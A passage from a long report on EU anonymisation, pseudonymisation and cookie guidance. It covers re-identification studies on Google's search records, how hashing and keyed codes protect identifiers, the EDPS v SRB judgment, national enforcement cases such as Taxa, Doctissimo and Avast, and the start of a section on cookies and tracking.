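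| Divide the risk among five independent teams of attackers | 0.47% |

The third step raises the limit. If V is the share of people an attacker could identify in the data, the team requires

1 − (1 − 0.3V)(1 − 0.126V) ≤ 0.01

and this gives a V of 2.35%. The contracts and audits enter the calculation here, since the team assumes that they keep the chance of a deliberate attack at 30% or less.

The result depends on some of these assumptions. If the chance of an attack is 50%, the limit falls to 0.32%, still above the measured rate. With 25 teams of attackers instead of five, the limit falls to roughly the measured rate. If all 761 unsettled cases were correct, the rate would be 0.867%, well above the limit, although the team reasonably considers that very unlikely.

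The 5% starting point matters more than any of these adjustments, and it is the hardest to defend here. It comes from standards and guidance for sharing sensitive data in general, but Google's records cover nearly all 458 million inhabitants of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). An attacker who could identify 0.47% of them would identify more than two million people. The measured rate does not apply to the whole population, because the team chose people with detailed public profiles, who are easier to find than most.

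### Why the two teams disagree

Both teams identified real people in the data, so their findings are compatible, but they tested different weaknesses. D'Entremont and colleagues expected the detection software to miss some names and addresses, but did not search for them. They calculated instead that the software would have to catch at least 88% of such identifiers, and noted that published tools do so. Sánchez and colleagues searched for the identifiers the software had missed, so the 0.094% does not measure how often their method would succeed. Their dozen successes in 100 records are not an estimate for the population either, because Gemini had picked those 100 from 421,314 as the easiest to identify.

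This difference also undermines the Commission's argument, in its decision, that an attacker who assumed that a name in a query was the searcher's own would be wrong more than 99% of the time. That may be true of queries with names in general, but an attacker can pick out those that begin with "my name is".

The teams also apply different standards. Sánchez and colleagues read the law as requiring that nobody can be identified unequivocally, "without exception". The Court of Justice is less strict and accepts an insignificant risk. D'Entremont and colleagues use an average risk, and acknowledge that it can hide individuals who face a much higher one. They also say the EDPB's draft appears to require an insignificant likelihood of identification for every searcher. On that reading, the people who typed their own names count heavily against the Commission's rules, however low the average is.

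The papers also disagree about contracts. Sánchez and colleagues argue that a contractual prohibition cannot stop a malicious employee or a thief, and they cite the EDPB's statement that such measures do not by themselves make data anonymous. D'Entremont and colleagues consider the Commission's controls fairly comprehensive and build them into their limit. The dispute has a limited effect on their result, because even if an attack were certain, the steps in the table would give a limit of 0.2%, about twice the measured rate.

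The teams largely agree about people whom others search for. The Commission holds that the Digital Markets Act protects only the person who typed the query. If someone searches for the footballer Kylian Mbappé, Google has to hide the searcher's identity but not Mbappé's. The EDPB accepted this reading in May 2026, but added that the GDPR still fully protects the people named. Sánchez and colleagues describe a woman who gave only her own first name but her boyfriend's full name, and asked where she could see him. They identified him but not her, so the Commission's criteria would not count the case. D'Entremont and colleagues conclude that the records as a whole should count as personal data, because nobody can reliably separate the searchers from the people they search for.

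### Who supplied the data, and the Commission's answers

Google supplied the records and the computing environment for both studies. It funded the study by d'Entremont and colleagues, who state that it had no role beyond checking the matches, and it covered the expenses of Sánchez and colleagues, who state that their views are their own. Google had opposed the Commission's rules since the first draft in April, so it stood to gain from successful attacks. If that interest had influenced its checking, it would probably have confirmed too many matches, which makes the low rate more credible. Sánchez and Stalla-Bourdillon, who each worked on one of the two attacks, had also criticised the April draft before they saw the records, in *Search Data, Privacy, and the Limits of Heuristics*, written with Lison.

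The Commission had already responded to an attack by Google. Google told journalists in April that its security team had connected queries to named users in less than two hours. The Commission replied that 10 to 15 engineers, with outside experts, had worked for at least two months without the security controls that recipients face, and had presented hand-picked worst cases. It still tightened the rules, raising the minimum group from 50 users to 1,000. The Commission's own outside experts tried to reassemble people's search histories with a language model. They reviewed the five most sensitive of 30,000 possible histories, and none directly identified anyone.

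The objection about effort is weaker against three academics who spent under $50, although they too examined only selected records. Before the November studies appeared, the European Commission undertook to assess new test results, including those of independent third parties, and said it could reopen the case if the facts had materially changed. Google maintains that the measures require it "to provide personal data to recipients".

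### The medicines agency's clinical reports

The European Medicines Agency publishes reports of the clinical trials behind new drugs, after the companies have anonymised them. Its guidance proposes a maximum re-identification risk of 0.09, which corresponds to hiding each patient among 11 people. Branson and colleagues (2020) tested a report that a company had anonymised under this policy. According to the summary by d'Entremont and colleagues, Branson's team tried to identify 500 patients in the United States. After 170 hours they had six suspected matches, all of low confidence, and only social media and death records had been useful.

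Even if all six matches were correct, they would amount to 1.2% of the patients, far below 9%. The result supports the agency's limit for that report, against attackers who don't know the patients. But this was one report, and the six matches were suspected, not confirmed. El Emam, who co-wrote the 2015 critique of the Working Party's opinion, worked on both this test and the 2026 search study, so the two are not fully independent evidence about the method.

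### What an intruder test can measure

The method d'Entremont and colleagues used is based on data protection guidance. The UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, describes a "motivated intruder" as a reasonably competent person who uses the internet, libraries and public documents and may question people who know the target. Results depend heavily on what testers allow this person to do. In a test for the UK's Office for National Statistics, researchers looked for 50 people in a labour survey and correctly matched 12% using freely available information. This rose to 24% once they had bought commercial data, at a cost of about £13 per person. When the same office tested its 2021 census results, 59 of the 81 claims staff made concerned their own family and friends. An ethics board barred d'Entremont and colleagues from trying to identify family and friends in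 Google's records, so their rate excludes the attackers who may know most.

A successful attack can refute a claim that nobody is identifiable, and it shows the rule-maker which safeguard failed. An unsuccessful attack is much weaker evidence, because it covers only the people, methods and outside data that the testers tried. A test on 500 patients could easily miss a risk of one in a thousand. Better tools may also succeed later where the test failed. In the Google test, the largely automated procedure found 0.122% of its targets, while the one that kept a final human review found 0.045%, although the targets also differed.

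Outsiders also cannot run every test in the EDPB's draft, because comparing outputs with and without one person's data requires the original records, which only Google holds. An attack also cannot establish how much risk is acceptable. The Commission set numbers for users, groups and query lengths but no maximum re-identification rate, so Sánchez and colleagues applied a standard of zero, while d'Entremont and colleagues used 0.47%.

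## Pseudonymisation guidance and the courts

People who pseudonymise data usually keep the means to reverse it. A hospital that replaces patients' names with codes, for example, may need to identify a patient again if a study finds something she should know. Re-identifying patients with the hospital's own list therefore doesn't show that the technique is weak. The authorities' guidance documents covered both the engineering question of whether anyone without the list can get from a code to a name and the legal question of whether the coded data counts as personal data for those people. Their engineering advice has held up well, but in 2025 the EU's highest court rejected part of their legal reading.

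### Tables, hashes and keys

The simplest way for a clinic to pseudonymise records filed under patients' phone numbers is to use a lookup table. The clinic gives each number a random code, writes the pair in the table and locks the table away. Because the codes are random, nobody can calculate a phone number from its code, or the code from the number. But the table needs a row for every patient, and a thief who copies it can match every code to its phone number.

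The clinic can calculate the codes with a hash function instead of storing a table. The same number always produces the same code, so the clinic can recognise a returning patient. But anyone who knows which function the clinic used can do the same calculation. A keyed hash prevents this by mixing a secret key into the calculation, so only someone with the key can produce the codes.

Encryption also depends on a secret key, but the key holder can turn a code directly back into the original number. With a keyed hash, even the key holder has to try candidate numbers until one matches.

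### Hashing a billion phone numbers

The attack on hashed identity numbers that the Working Party described in 2014 works equally well on nine-digit phone numbers. Suppose the clinic publishes its records with each phone number hashed using SHA-256, a common function that uses no key. A high-end graphics card calculates more than ten billion such hashes a second, so an attacker can hash all billion possible numbers in about a tenth of a second. The full list of phone numbers and their hashes takes up around 36 gigabytes and fits on a laptop.

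An attacker who knows more about the phone numbers has a shorter list to check. According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority and EDPS Release Guidance on Hashing for Data Pseudonymization*, the Spanish authority gave the example of an attacker who knows that the hashes come from Spanish phone numbers of a particular operator.

A slower hash function gives only limited extra protection. If each hash takes a tenth of a second, computing a billion of them takes about three years on one processor core, but only 12 days on a hundred. A secret key gives much stronger protection, provided that it is hard to guess. The EDPB recommends something like a random string of 20 letters and digits. If the string mixes capital and small letters, there are about 7 × 10^35 possibilities, and trying them all at ten billion a second would take about two billion billion years.

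An easily guessed key gives almost no protection. In the EDPB's example, a clinic uses the date on which it made the codes as the key. An attacker who knows that a particular patient is in the data can hash that patient's number with every date in the past ten years, about 3,650 attempts, and see which result appears in the records. The matching date is the key, and with it the attacker can carry out the billion-number attack as before.

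### The guidance from 2007 to 2025

In Opinion 4/2007 on the concept of personal data, the Article 29 Working Party said that whether someone is identifiable depends on the circumstances. A common surname does not pick someone out of a whole country but may well pick out a pupil in a classroom (an example quoted in Korff 2025). The Working Party reasoned similarly about drug trials in which doctors send the company coded results and keep the patients' names. If the scheme allowed patients to be identified later, for instance to warn them of a side effect, the coded results were personal data for the company. Another organisation holding the same results might not be holding personal data, as long as the scheme it worked under ruled out re-identification and technical measures backed this up.

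The 2014 opinion on anonymisation was stricter, since it counted any extract as personal while the original records existed.

In November 2019 the Spanish authority (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) jointly published a more practical document, *Introduction to the hash function as a personal data pseudonymisation technique*, for organisations that wanted to use hashing as a safeguard. Its suggestions include encrypting an identifier before hashing it and adding a "salt", an extra value that changes the result. The Spanish edition, *Introducción al hash*, distinguishes between salts that an organisation reuses and salts that it uses only once. A single-use salt prevents anyone, including researchers with a good reason, from linking two records about the same patient.

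The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, issued reports in 2019, 2021 and 2022. According to SCL's *Pseudonymisation best practices and techniques* (2019), the first report compared techniques and discussed how to choose among them, weighing protection against the usefulness of the data and the size of the system.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025), which the Board adopted as a consultation draft in January 2025, cover much of the same ground and add the idea of a "pseudonymisation domain". This is the set of people who must not be able to trace the data back, together with the systems and information they have. If the domain is three analysts in a locked-down office, the organisation may be able to leave ages and job titles as they are. If it includes criminals who might steal the file, the organisation has to assume much more outside knowledge and alter more of the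 data. (Google, in a consultation reply, objected that predicting what criminals can do is speculative.)

### The quality of the engineering advice

The technical half of the 2025 draft is consistent with standard cryptography and covers the mistakes organisations are likely to make. The EDPB warns against using a plain SHA-256 hash of a name. It advises building keyed functions on slow password hashes such as Argon2, which helps protect the data if the key leaks. It also expects organisations to plan for replacing an algorithm that researchers have weakened, preferably by applying a second keyed function to the old codes without restoring the names.

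The EDPB recognises that an attacker may not need the key. If a hospital's computers will turn any phone number into its code on request, an intruder can submit a million numbers and build a lookup table from the answers. It therefore recommends limiting and logging such requests.

The EDPB also warns that keeping the same code for a person for years can reveal who they are, because all their records can be joined and the combination may be recognisable even though no single record is. The EDPB prefers a new code for each transaction where the purpose allows it. An organisation can also choose a new random key every day, so that only records from the same day can be joined.

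Hospitals that want to combine their data could share one key, as Germany's regional cancer registries have done for a national pool, but then every participant can trace the others' records and the key is stored in many places. The EDPB generally advises against this. It suggests a trusted service that receives the identifiers but no medical data and returns matching codes. In a stronger version, the hospitals first apply a shared key and the service then applies its own, so the service never sees the identifiers.

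The main technical faults are gaps. The EDPB tells organisations to decide on a key length but suggests no minimum, and it gives no figure for the "reasonable effort" that a code must withstand. The definitions also need work. In *The EDPB 01/2025 Guidelines on Pseudonymisation*, Stalla-Bourdillon (2025) objects that the EDPB defines a direct identifier as, in essence, a reference that distinguishes one person from others. That definition also covers pseudonyms, although pseudonymisation relies on removing direct identifiers and keeping pseudonyms. Stalla-Bourdillon proposes asking separately whether a value is unique to one person and whether an attacker could obtain the information linking it to that person.

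These faults would not lead a careful engineer to choose an unsafe method, as the 2014 ratings of k-anonymity could.

### The legal reading in the 2025 draft

Paragraph 22 of the draft contains two statements that are hard to reconcile. The EDPB first wrote that coded data is personal if someone could use additional information to attribute it to a person, and that this "also holds true" if different people hold the data and the additional information. In the next sentence it applied the usual test, under which the data is personal if someone could combine it with the additional information by means reasonably likely to be used.

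The location of the key matters a great deal under the qualified statement, since a research institute may have no realistic way of getting the hospital's key, but it does not matter under the strict one. The EDPB left out the qualification where most readers would have needed it. The draft's executive summary contains only the strict statement, and so does the EDPB's two-page leaflet, *Pseudonymisation when and how to apply it* (2025), under the question of whether pseudonymised data is still personal.

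Stalla-Bourdillon noted that the EDPB did not mention Breyer or the Court of Justice's other main judgments on identifiability, though she thought its approach and the Court's could be reconciled. The EDPB was also arguing for the strict view in a pending case on this question, in which the Court had allowed it to intervene in November 2023.

### What the courts accepted before 2025

A French case is the strongest example of the strict view. The advertising company JCDecaux wanted to fit its panels at La Défense, a business district next to Paris, with sensors that would count pedestrians by picking up the hardware addresses of their phones. It planned to cut off part of each address and hash the rest with a salt. The CNIL refused permission in 2015, and in February 2017 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, upheld the refusal. The judges held that data is anonymous only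 if identification is impossible for the company and everyone else, and that it remains possible while someone can single out a person or link two records about them. Singling out and linking are two of the Working Party's three criteria from 2014.

JCDecaux's case was especially weak because it wanted to measure how often the same people came back during the trial, which requires linking their visits. Changing the key every day would have protected passers-by better but made that measurement impossible. The salt kept outsiders from reading the addresses, but JCDecaux could still follow each phone.

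The Court of Justice had already taken a less absolute position in October 2016 in Breyer, the case about website visitors' IP addresses, but both sides could cite the ruling. Supporters of the strict view stressed that an IP address could be personal data even if someone other than the website operator held the visitor's name. Their opponents stressed that the Court had still examined whether the operator had a lawful and realistic way to get the name, which would have been pointless if it were enough for anyone to hold the key.

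### EDPS v SRB

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled that argument in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, wrote down or converted the shares and other capital instruments of the Spanish bank Banco Popular and had the bank sold. It then asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they were owed compensation.

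They had to register with proof of identity before they could comment through an online form. Each comment received a random 33-digit code. The staff who read the comments could not see the names or the list linking names to codes. In all, 2,855 people sent 23,822 comments, most of them duplicates. In June 2019 the SRB passed 1,104 comments, with their codes, to the consultancy Deloitte, which had valued the bank. Deloitte never had access to the names.

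The SRB's privacy statement did not mention Deloitte, and the EDPS received five complaints. In 2020 the EDPS found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte might receive their personal data. The SRB argued that the data Deloitte received was not personal data. In 2023 the General Court, the EU's lower court, sided with the SRB because the EDPS had not examined whether Deloitte could identify anyone. On appeal the EDPB supported the EDPS, and the European Commission supported the SRB.

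On 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice rejected the strict view. It held that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal "in all cases and for every person", because the safeguards may prevent an outsider from identifying people. For the comments not to be personal data for Deloitte, it must be unable to lift the safeguards while it handles them, and the safeguards must also stop it from identifying the commenters by any other means, such as cross-checking with other information. The Court added that some duties, such as informing people, make no sense for an organisation that cannot possibly tell who they are.

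The EDPS nevertheless won on its original point, that the SRB should have named Deloitte as a recipient. The duty to name recipients applies when an organisation collects the data, so the Court judged it from the SRB's position at that moment. The SRB could identify everyone who had commented, so it had to name Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them too. The Court explained that people need this information to decide whether to hand over their data. It also held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to its author, which the General Court had doubted. It set aside the 2023 judgment and sent the SRB's remaining complaint, about good administration, back to the General Court.

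| Position in the guidance or in the authorities' argument | After the judgment |
|---|---|
| Coded data stays personal even if another party holds the key (2025 draft) | Wrong as a general rule; it depends on what the holder can realistically do |
| An extract is personal "for any party" while the original records exist (2014 opinion) | Wrong for the same reason |
| Data is personal if someone could combine it with the key by reasonably likely means (2025 draft) | Consistent with the judgment |
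| Coded data is personal for the organisation that keeps the key | Confirmed |
| Treating coded data as non-personal for a recipient would let organisations evade the law (EDPB's argument in court) | Rejected; the data is personal again if it reaches someone who may be able to identify people |

The rule in the last row limits what a recipient gains. If Deloitte passed the comments to a firm that might match them with other records, the comments would be personal data for that transfer and for everything the firm did with them. The Court relied on its earlier ruling on vehicle identification numbers, which held that data supplied to such a recipient is also indirectly personal for the organisation that supplies it.

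Lawyers disagree more about emphasis than about the result. Chiara (2025) puts the relative view in the title of *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, whereas Stalla-Bourdillon, in *Between nuance and caution*, calls the judgment a landmark but pairs its nuance with caution. Caution is justified, since the Court never decided whether the comments were personal data for Deloitte. The EDPS had argued that nothing stopped Deloitte from working out who wrote them. Free text can identify its author, for instance if someone mentions an unusual shareholding, and random codes don't prevent that. The Court did not need to examine this argument because it could decide the case on the basis of the SRB's own position.

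None of these judgments therefore tested the engineering advice. The SRB had used random codes and a separate list, a method with no formula to break, so the Court did not have to consider whether someone could crack the codes. In JCDecaux the judges did not need to ask how hard the hash was to reverse, because the company itself could track the phones. Breyer involved no pseudonymisation technique. A judge might have to assess a hash if a company claimed that hashing without a key made its data anonymous for a recipient, and the calculation with a billion phone numbers would then be the evidence.

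### How the EDPB responded

When the EDPB opened the consultation in January 2025, it said the consultation would allow it to take account of later case law. After the judgment, it held a stakeholder event in December 2025. The Greek insurers' association, ΕΑΕΕ (2025), circulated the discussion paper to its members and expected the final pseudonymisation text and the new anonymisation draft in 2026.

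Only the anonymisation draft has appeared. In it the EDPB accepts, citing EDPS v SRB, that the same information may be anonymous for some organisations and personal for others. The EDPB also uses the case as a worked example of the duty to inform and repeats the Court's rule on onward transfers.

It also limits the effect of the judgment in two ways, the more important of which concerns contractors. If a company handles data on another organisation's instructions, the EDPB judges whether the data are personal from the position of the organisation giving the instructions. For example, when an online shop sends customer records to an agency for analysis, the records are personal data for the agency because the shop can identify the customers, even if the agency cannot. The EDPB argues from the purpose of the GDPR that organisations could otherwise escape the law by outsourcing, but it cites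 no judgment that decides the point. The Court had discussed what Deloitte could do without settling whether Deloitte was acting on the SRB's instructions. Since analysis and data hosting are often contract work, this rule may decide more cases than the relative view does, though a court could still reject it.

The other limit concerns advertising. In the EDPB's example, several websites tell an advertising company which pages each visitor views, under a code derived from the characteristics of the visitor's device. The company receives no names, but uses the codes to build profiles and choose adverts. The EDPB considers this identification because the company can tell one person from another and treat them differently. JCDecaux would presumably fail this test as well. Stalla-Bourdillon reads the Court's 2024 judgment in IAB Europe, a case about online advertising, in much the same way. She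 argues that when the purpose is profiling, distinguishing one person from another is enough for identification.

The EDPB has not fully corrected the document that the judgment contradicts. A June 2026 copy of its online list of guidelines still shows Guidelines 01/2025 as a text whose consultation has closed, and no final version seems to have followed by early December. A research institute that receives a hospital's coded records can therefore read in the EDPB's February 2025 leaflet that the records are personal data wherever the key is, and in its July 2026 draft that this depends on what the institute itself could do.

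## Whether organisations followed the anonymisation guidance

The court cases on pseudonymisation clarified what the law requires, but they provide little evidence of what ordinary organisations do with their data. No survey measures how many anonymise it as the authorities recommend. Anonymisation is harder to check than cookie banners, which anyone can inspect, because most supposedly anonymous datasets sit on company servers where few outsiders see them.

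There are two kinds of evidence, both partial. Enforcement decisions describe in detail how a few organisations went wrong, and practitioners' comments to the EDPB describe what people who try to comply find difficult, but neither shows what share of organisations followed the guidance.

Guidance is not binding, so an authority can fine an organisation only if it finds a breach of the law, such as keeping personal data too long or using it without a legal ground. In the cases below, the organisations argued that their data was anonymous, and the authorities had to check whether this was true.

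### The taxi company that deleted only names

In autumn 2018 the Danish authority inspected the taxi company Taxa 4x35, which said it made its booking records anonymous after two years. The company deleted customers' names at that point but kept their phone numbers, together with the addresses of each trip, for three more years. In a statement on the EDPB's website, *The Danish Data Protection Agency proposes a DKK 1,2 million fine* (2019), the authority reported 8,873,333 records of trips more than two years old.

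Taxa said that the phone number was the key to its database and that it needed the records to develop its business. The authority replied that a company may not keep personal data for three extra years just because its system makes compliance burdensome. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Taxa had also turned phone numbers into "anonymous" account numbers, and admitted that it needed only an account number, not the phone number.

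Using account numbers alone would not have solved the problem either, because they would still have linked all of a customer's trips. It is often easy to work out who takes a taxi from the same house every weekday morning.

Danish authorities cannot impose such fines themselves, so the authority reported Taxa to the police and proposed a fine of DKK 1.2 million (about €160,000), roughly 2% of the company's annual turnover. In January 2023 the district court in Frederiksberg found Taxa guilty but fined it only DKK 100,000. The court started from DKK 300,000, partly because it saw no proof that Taxa had profited from the data, then cut that by two-thirds because the case had taken so long. The prosecution appealed for a larger fine.

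The furniture company ILVA, which the authority also inspected in autumn 2018, had kept the details of about 350,000 customers too long. In this case too, a district court cut a proposed fine of DKK 1.5 million to DKK 100,000, but the High Court restored the full amount in September 2025 (Littler, *The Danish High Court increases GDPR fine to DKK 1.5 million*, 2025). Fines as low as those the district courts set may well have cost less than replacing a database.

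### Health quizzes, browsing histories and patient files

Doctissimo runs a French health website with articles, forums and quizzes. The campaign group Privacy International complained about it to the CNIL, and Doctissimo claimed that some of the data it kept was anonymous. Stalla-Bourdillon recounts that a contractor had changed only two items in the quiz data, replacing users' pseudonyms with random strings and hashing their IP addresses without a secret key.

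In 2023 the CNIL rejected Doctissimo's claim that the data was anonymous. Doctissimo knew how the contractor had calculated the hashes, so it could recover the IP addresses by trying every possibility. There are only about 4.3 billion addresses of the older, still common type. Doctissimo had also kept forum posts unaltered, and people may identify themselves in what they write. The company objected that nobody had demonstrated a risk of re-identification, but the CNIL did not accept this defence. It fined Doctissimo €380,000, which also covered faults in security and cookie consent.

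The Czech authority's case against Avast, which makes antivirus software, involved far more people. In 2019 Avast passed the browsing histories of about 100 million users to its sister company Jumpshot, which sold market analysis. Each history carried a unique identifier. Avast told users that the data was anonymous and used only to analyse trends. The authority concluded that even an incomplete browsing history can be personal data, because someone may be able to re-identify at least some of the users. For example, a history can include a visit to the person's own profile page. In 2024 the authority fined Avast CZK 351 million (about €13.9 million), and considered the breach more serious because Avast sells privacy protection.

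Cegedim Santé, a French supplier of software for doctors' practices, collected patient records from a panel of doctors and passed them on for health studies. The records had no names, but each patient of a given doctor had a fixed code, so their diagnoses and prescriptions could be linked over time. The CNIL found that the data was pseudonymised and that the company needed an authorisation to process it. It fined the company €800,000 in September 2024.

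The search engine Qwant sent data about its users to Microsoft, which supplied its adverts, and considered that data anonymous. In 2025 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, decided that the data was only pseudonymised, despite Qwant's considerable precautions against re-identification. It issued a reminder of the company's legal obligations and did not fine it.

In these cases, the organisation removes or scrambles the obvious identifying details, keeps an identifier that stays the same for each person, and wrongly calls the result anonymous. This is rarely accidental, because the persistent identifier is usually what makes the data valuable. Taxa's database depended on it, and researchers who buy patient histories want to know what happened to the same patient a year later.

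### How the French and Italian authorities applied the criteria

The 2014 opinion gave organisations two routes to anonymity: meeting all three of its criteria or thoroughly evaluating the risk of identification. Stalla-Bourdillon compared how two authorities applied this test in 2023, the CNIL to Doctissimo and the Italian authority to a medical database called THIN.

Doctissimo had no thorough evaluation to present, so the CNIL applied the three criteria. It started with singling out, which it took to mean whether the records distinguish one user from another. The records did so because every user had an ID.

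The company behind the Italian database, Thin S.r.l., had done much more. Family doctors who used a certain program to manage their patients' files could install an extra module that transformed the data and sent it to the company. An outside firm, acting for the doctors, checked the result and blocked any record that occurred fewer than ten times. Thin commissioned tests of the re-identification risk on three datasets from the database, and said that it had followed the European Medicines Agency's guidance. The agency had chosen the database, after an open tender, for six years of studies on medicines.

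The Italian authority still refused to treat the data as anonymous because it found that Thin had not dealt properly with singling out. In Stalla-Bourdillon's reading, the authority seems to have closed the evaluation route to any organisation that applies k-anonymity and gives patients codes. The decision is hard to reconcile with the 2014 ratings table, which lists k-anonymity as removing the risk of singling out. One possible explanation is that the threshold of ten applied to individual records, while the codes linked each patient's records over time, and the combined history may well be unique.

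Stalla-Bourdillon points to two features of the case that may explain the severity. Thin refused to take any responsibility for the anonymisation, which its contracts assigned to the doctors. The doctors also received fuller information about their own patients in return for taking part, which suggests that someone could connect the coded data with the patient files. An ordinary research database would have neither feature, so another company with Thin's safeguards might succeed.

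Both authorities expected the organisation to prove that its data was anonymous. In February 2025, Advocate General Spielmann, advising the Court of Justice in EDPS v SRB, took the opposite view, that the authority should have shown why the pseudonymisation was insufficient. Stalla-Bourdillon calls this view problematic. Who has to produce the evidence matters a great deal, because an authority may be unable to show that an attack would succeed without running one.

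In its December 2024 opinion on AI models, the EDPB confirmed that the two routes are alternatives. Until then, organisations could not be sure that a thorough evaluation would ever be enough. Stalla-Bourdillon reports that many consultants and practitioners had concluded that data is anonymous only if the organisation has aggregated it and destroyed the individual records. That belief is stricter than the law, but it follows naturally from the 2014 opinion's rule on original records.

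### Which cases reach an authority

Enforcement decisions cannot show how common these failures are, because an authority learns of a dataset only through an inspection, a complaint or publicity. An inspection uncovered the Taxa case. Privacy International's complaint led to the Doctissimo case, and a family doctor reported Thin. Most people whose records are in a dataset don't know that it exists, so they cannot complain about it.

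The known anonymisation failures are probably simpler than average, because subtle errors are harder to detect. An inspector can see in minutes that a phone number is still in a database, but a specialist may need weeks to find out whether a table of hospital statistics leaks information.

Practitioners can read several detailed accounts of what failed, but few official examples of successful anonymisation. If an inspector is satisfied that a dataset is anonymous, there is no fine to announce and the authority may not publish anything. A handful of decisions over six years is therefore consistent with either widespread compliance or almost none.

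### What practitioners asked the EDPB for

On 12 December 2025 the EDPB held an online event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation for 115 people from industry, campaign groups, universities, law firms and public bodies. The participants agreed on little, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the EDPB's report.

Participants disagreed, for instance, about whether coded records could be anonymous when held by a contractor that cannot reverse the codes. Some thought they could, while others wanted to judge the records from the client's position, as the EDPB later did in its July 2026 draft. They also disagreed about whether an organisation must consider purely hypothetical threats such as hacking, and about how much it can be expected to know about everyone who might later receive the data.

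Participants wanted more legal certainty but could not agree on the form it should take. Some suggested a list of criteria, others a toolbox or general principles. Participants also asked for sector-specific guidance on health research and online advertising, examples of privacy technologies that organisations can rely on, and advice on managing keys. More than eleven years after the 2014 opinion, a representative of the Italian authority invited participants to submit technical examples of effective pseudonymisation.

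Some of this uncertainty was new, because the Court had decided EDPS v SRB only three months earlier. Whether a contractor could itself identify people would have mattered less under the stricter view that the authorities had held until then. The event is therefore weak evidence about why Taxa or Doctissimo failed years before.

In *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) found that respondents asked for a method of assessing risk in at least 13 of the 62 published replies to the consultation on the 2025 pseudonymisation draft, or about a fifth. The count comes from a Swedish research institute that has urged the EDPB to say how organisations should test anonymity, so the researchers had an interest in the result. The consultation concerned pseudonymisation, but organisations need much the same risk assessment for anonymisation.

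Some replies that complained about the guidance were not asking for clarity. Brännvall and colleagues report that many industry replies raised the idea of weighing the risk of a release against its usefulness. That would change the standard, because the GDPR's only test for anonymous data is whether identification is reasonably likely.

People with less to gain from looser rules also report confusion. A Swedish government inquiry into privacy technology in public administration found in 2026 that the lack of general guidelines for testing resistance to re-identification creates uncertainty. Brännvall and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Lestyán and colleagues in which practitioners reported having no coherent guidance on when a claim of anonymity holds. Brännvall and colleagues say they know of no data protection authority that has set values for the privacy parameters in differential privacy,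 such as ε. An organisation that chooses differential privacy, the best-proven technique, must therefore guess which values an authority would accept.

### Clear and ignored, or too strict and vague

In most of the enforcement cases, it is much more likely that organisations ignored clear guidance than that the guidance was too strict and vague to apply. The Working Party wrote in 2014 that replacing names with codes does not make data anonymous, and it described the attack on hashed values that defeated Doctissimo's method nine years later. Taxa did not need a numerical risk threshold to realise that a phone number identifies a customer. Avast, as a security company, would have had the expertise to understand the guidance.

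The decisions do not establish whether the staff concerned had read the opinion and disregarded it or had never heard of it. The remedy depends on which is true, since clearer drafting does not help an organisation that doesn't read the document. Taxa itself cited cost and convenience, and a better-written opinion would not have changed its database.

Thin's case fits the second explanation. The company had a threshold, an outside check and test results, but still could not satisfy the authority. The 2014 opinion did not specify how low the risk had to be. Qwant's case is closer to Thin's than to Taxa's, because Qwant took real precautions but overestimated their effect.

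Overly strict guidance may even have encouraged careless claims of anonymisation. If practitioners believe that individual records can never be anonymous while the originals exist, they will see no legal advantage in treating those records carefully rather than crudely. Some organisations will then give up on anonymisation, and others may call their data anonymous without doing the work. This is plausible, but neither the decisions nor the consultation replies can confirm it.

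The two kinds of evidence are also biased in opposite directions. Inspections and complaints tend to expose crude errors, which makes the guidance look clear and the organisations negligent. Events and consultations attract organisations that employ people to read draft guidelines, and these organisations are more likely to struggle with borderline cases than to leave phone numbers in a database. Many of them would also benefit from looser rules. So each explanation probably applies to a different group of organisations, and the evidence does not show which group is larger.

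## Cookie guidance and experiments on banner design

Researchers can inspect cookie banners, and they can also show different banners to different visitors and count the answers. The authorities largely agreed on which techniques the cookie rule covers, but partly contradicted one another on how a website must ask for consent.

### How a website recognises a browser

When someone opens a page, the browser sends a request to the site's server, which sends the page back. The server cannot tell a returning visitor from a new one unless something identifies the browser. A cookie can do this because it usually contains a unique number, as *User Tracking, Profiling, and Targeting in Online Advertising* explains. For example, the server's reply might tell the browser to keep the number 7F3K29 for a year. The browser then sends that number back with every later request to the same server.

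Companies can also use cookies to track people from site to site. When a newspaper page includes an advert, the browser may fetch it from an advertising company's server, which can set its own cookie containing an identifying number. If the reader then visits a recipe site that uses the same company, the browser sends the company that number, so the company knows that the same browser visited both pages. This is a third-party cookie, because it belongs to neither the newspaper nor the reader.

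Some browser makers have stopped supporting third-party cookies, and trackers have turned to other methods. A tracking pixel is a link to an image, often invisible, in a web page or email. The browser or email program fetches the image automatically, and the sender learns from that request that someone has opened the message. A tracking link has an identifier at the end of the web address, such as "?id=7F3K29". An online shop can give each advertising partner a different link, see which partner sent a customer, and pay that partner a commission.

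Device fingerprinting identifies a device without storing a number on it. A script reads and combines the browser version, language, screen size, installed fonts and similar settings. If one browser in 50 has a certain screen size, one in 40 a certain language and one in 500 a certain set of fonts, then about one in a million has all three, assuming the traits are independent. Italy's authority, the Garante, pointed out in its *Linee guida cookie e altri strumenti di tracciamento* (2021) that people can delete a cookie but not a fingerprint, because the company holds the resulting profile, and people may not know the profile exists.

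### The exemptions of 2012

The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 04/2012 on Cookie Consent Exemption* (2012) turned the law's exemption for strictly necessary cookies into a practical test. The user must have asked for a specific function that does not work without the cookie. Necessity depends on the user's point of view, so a website's need for advertising income is irrelevant.

| Purpose of the cookie | Consent needed? |
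|---|---|
| Remembering a shopping basket during a visit | No |
| Keeping someone logged in until they close the browser | No |
| Keeping someone logged in for later visits | Yes; a ticked "remember me (uses cookies)" box is enough |
| Sending all of a visitor's requests to the same one of several servers | No |
| Counting the site's own visitors | Yes |
| Limiting how often someone sees an advert | Yes |
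| Detecting fraudulent clicks on adverts | Yes |

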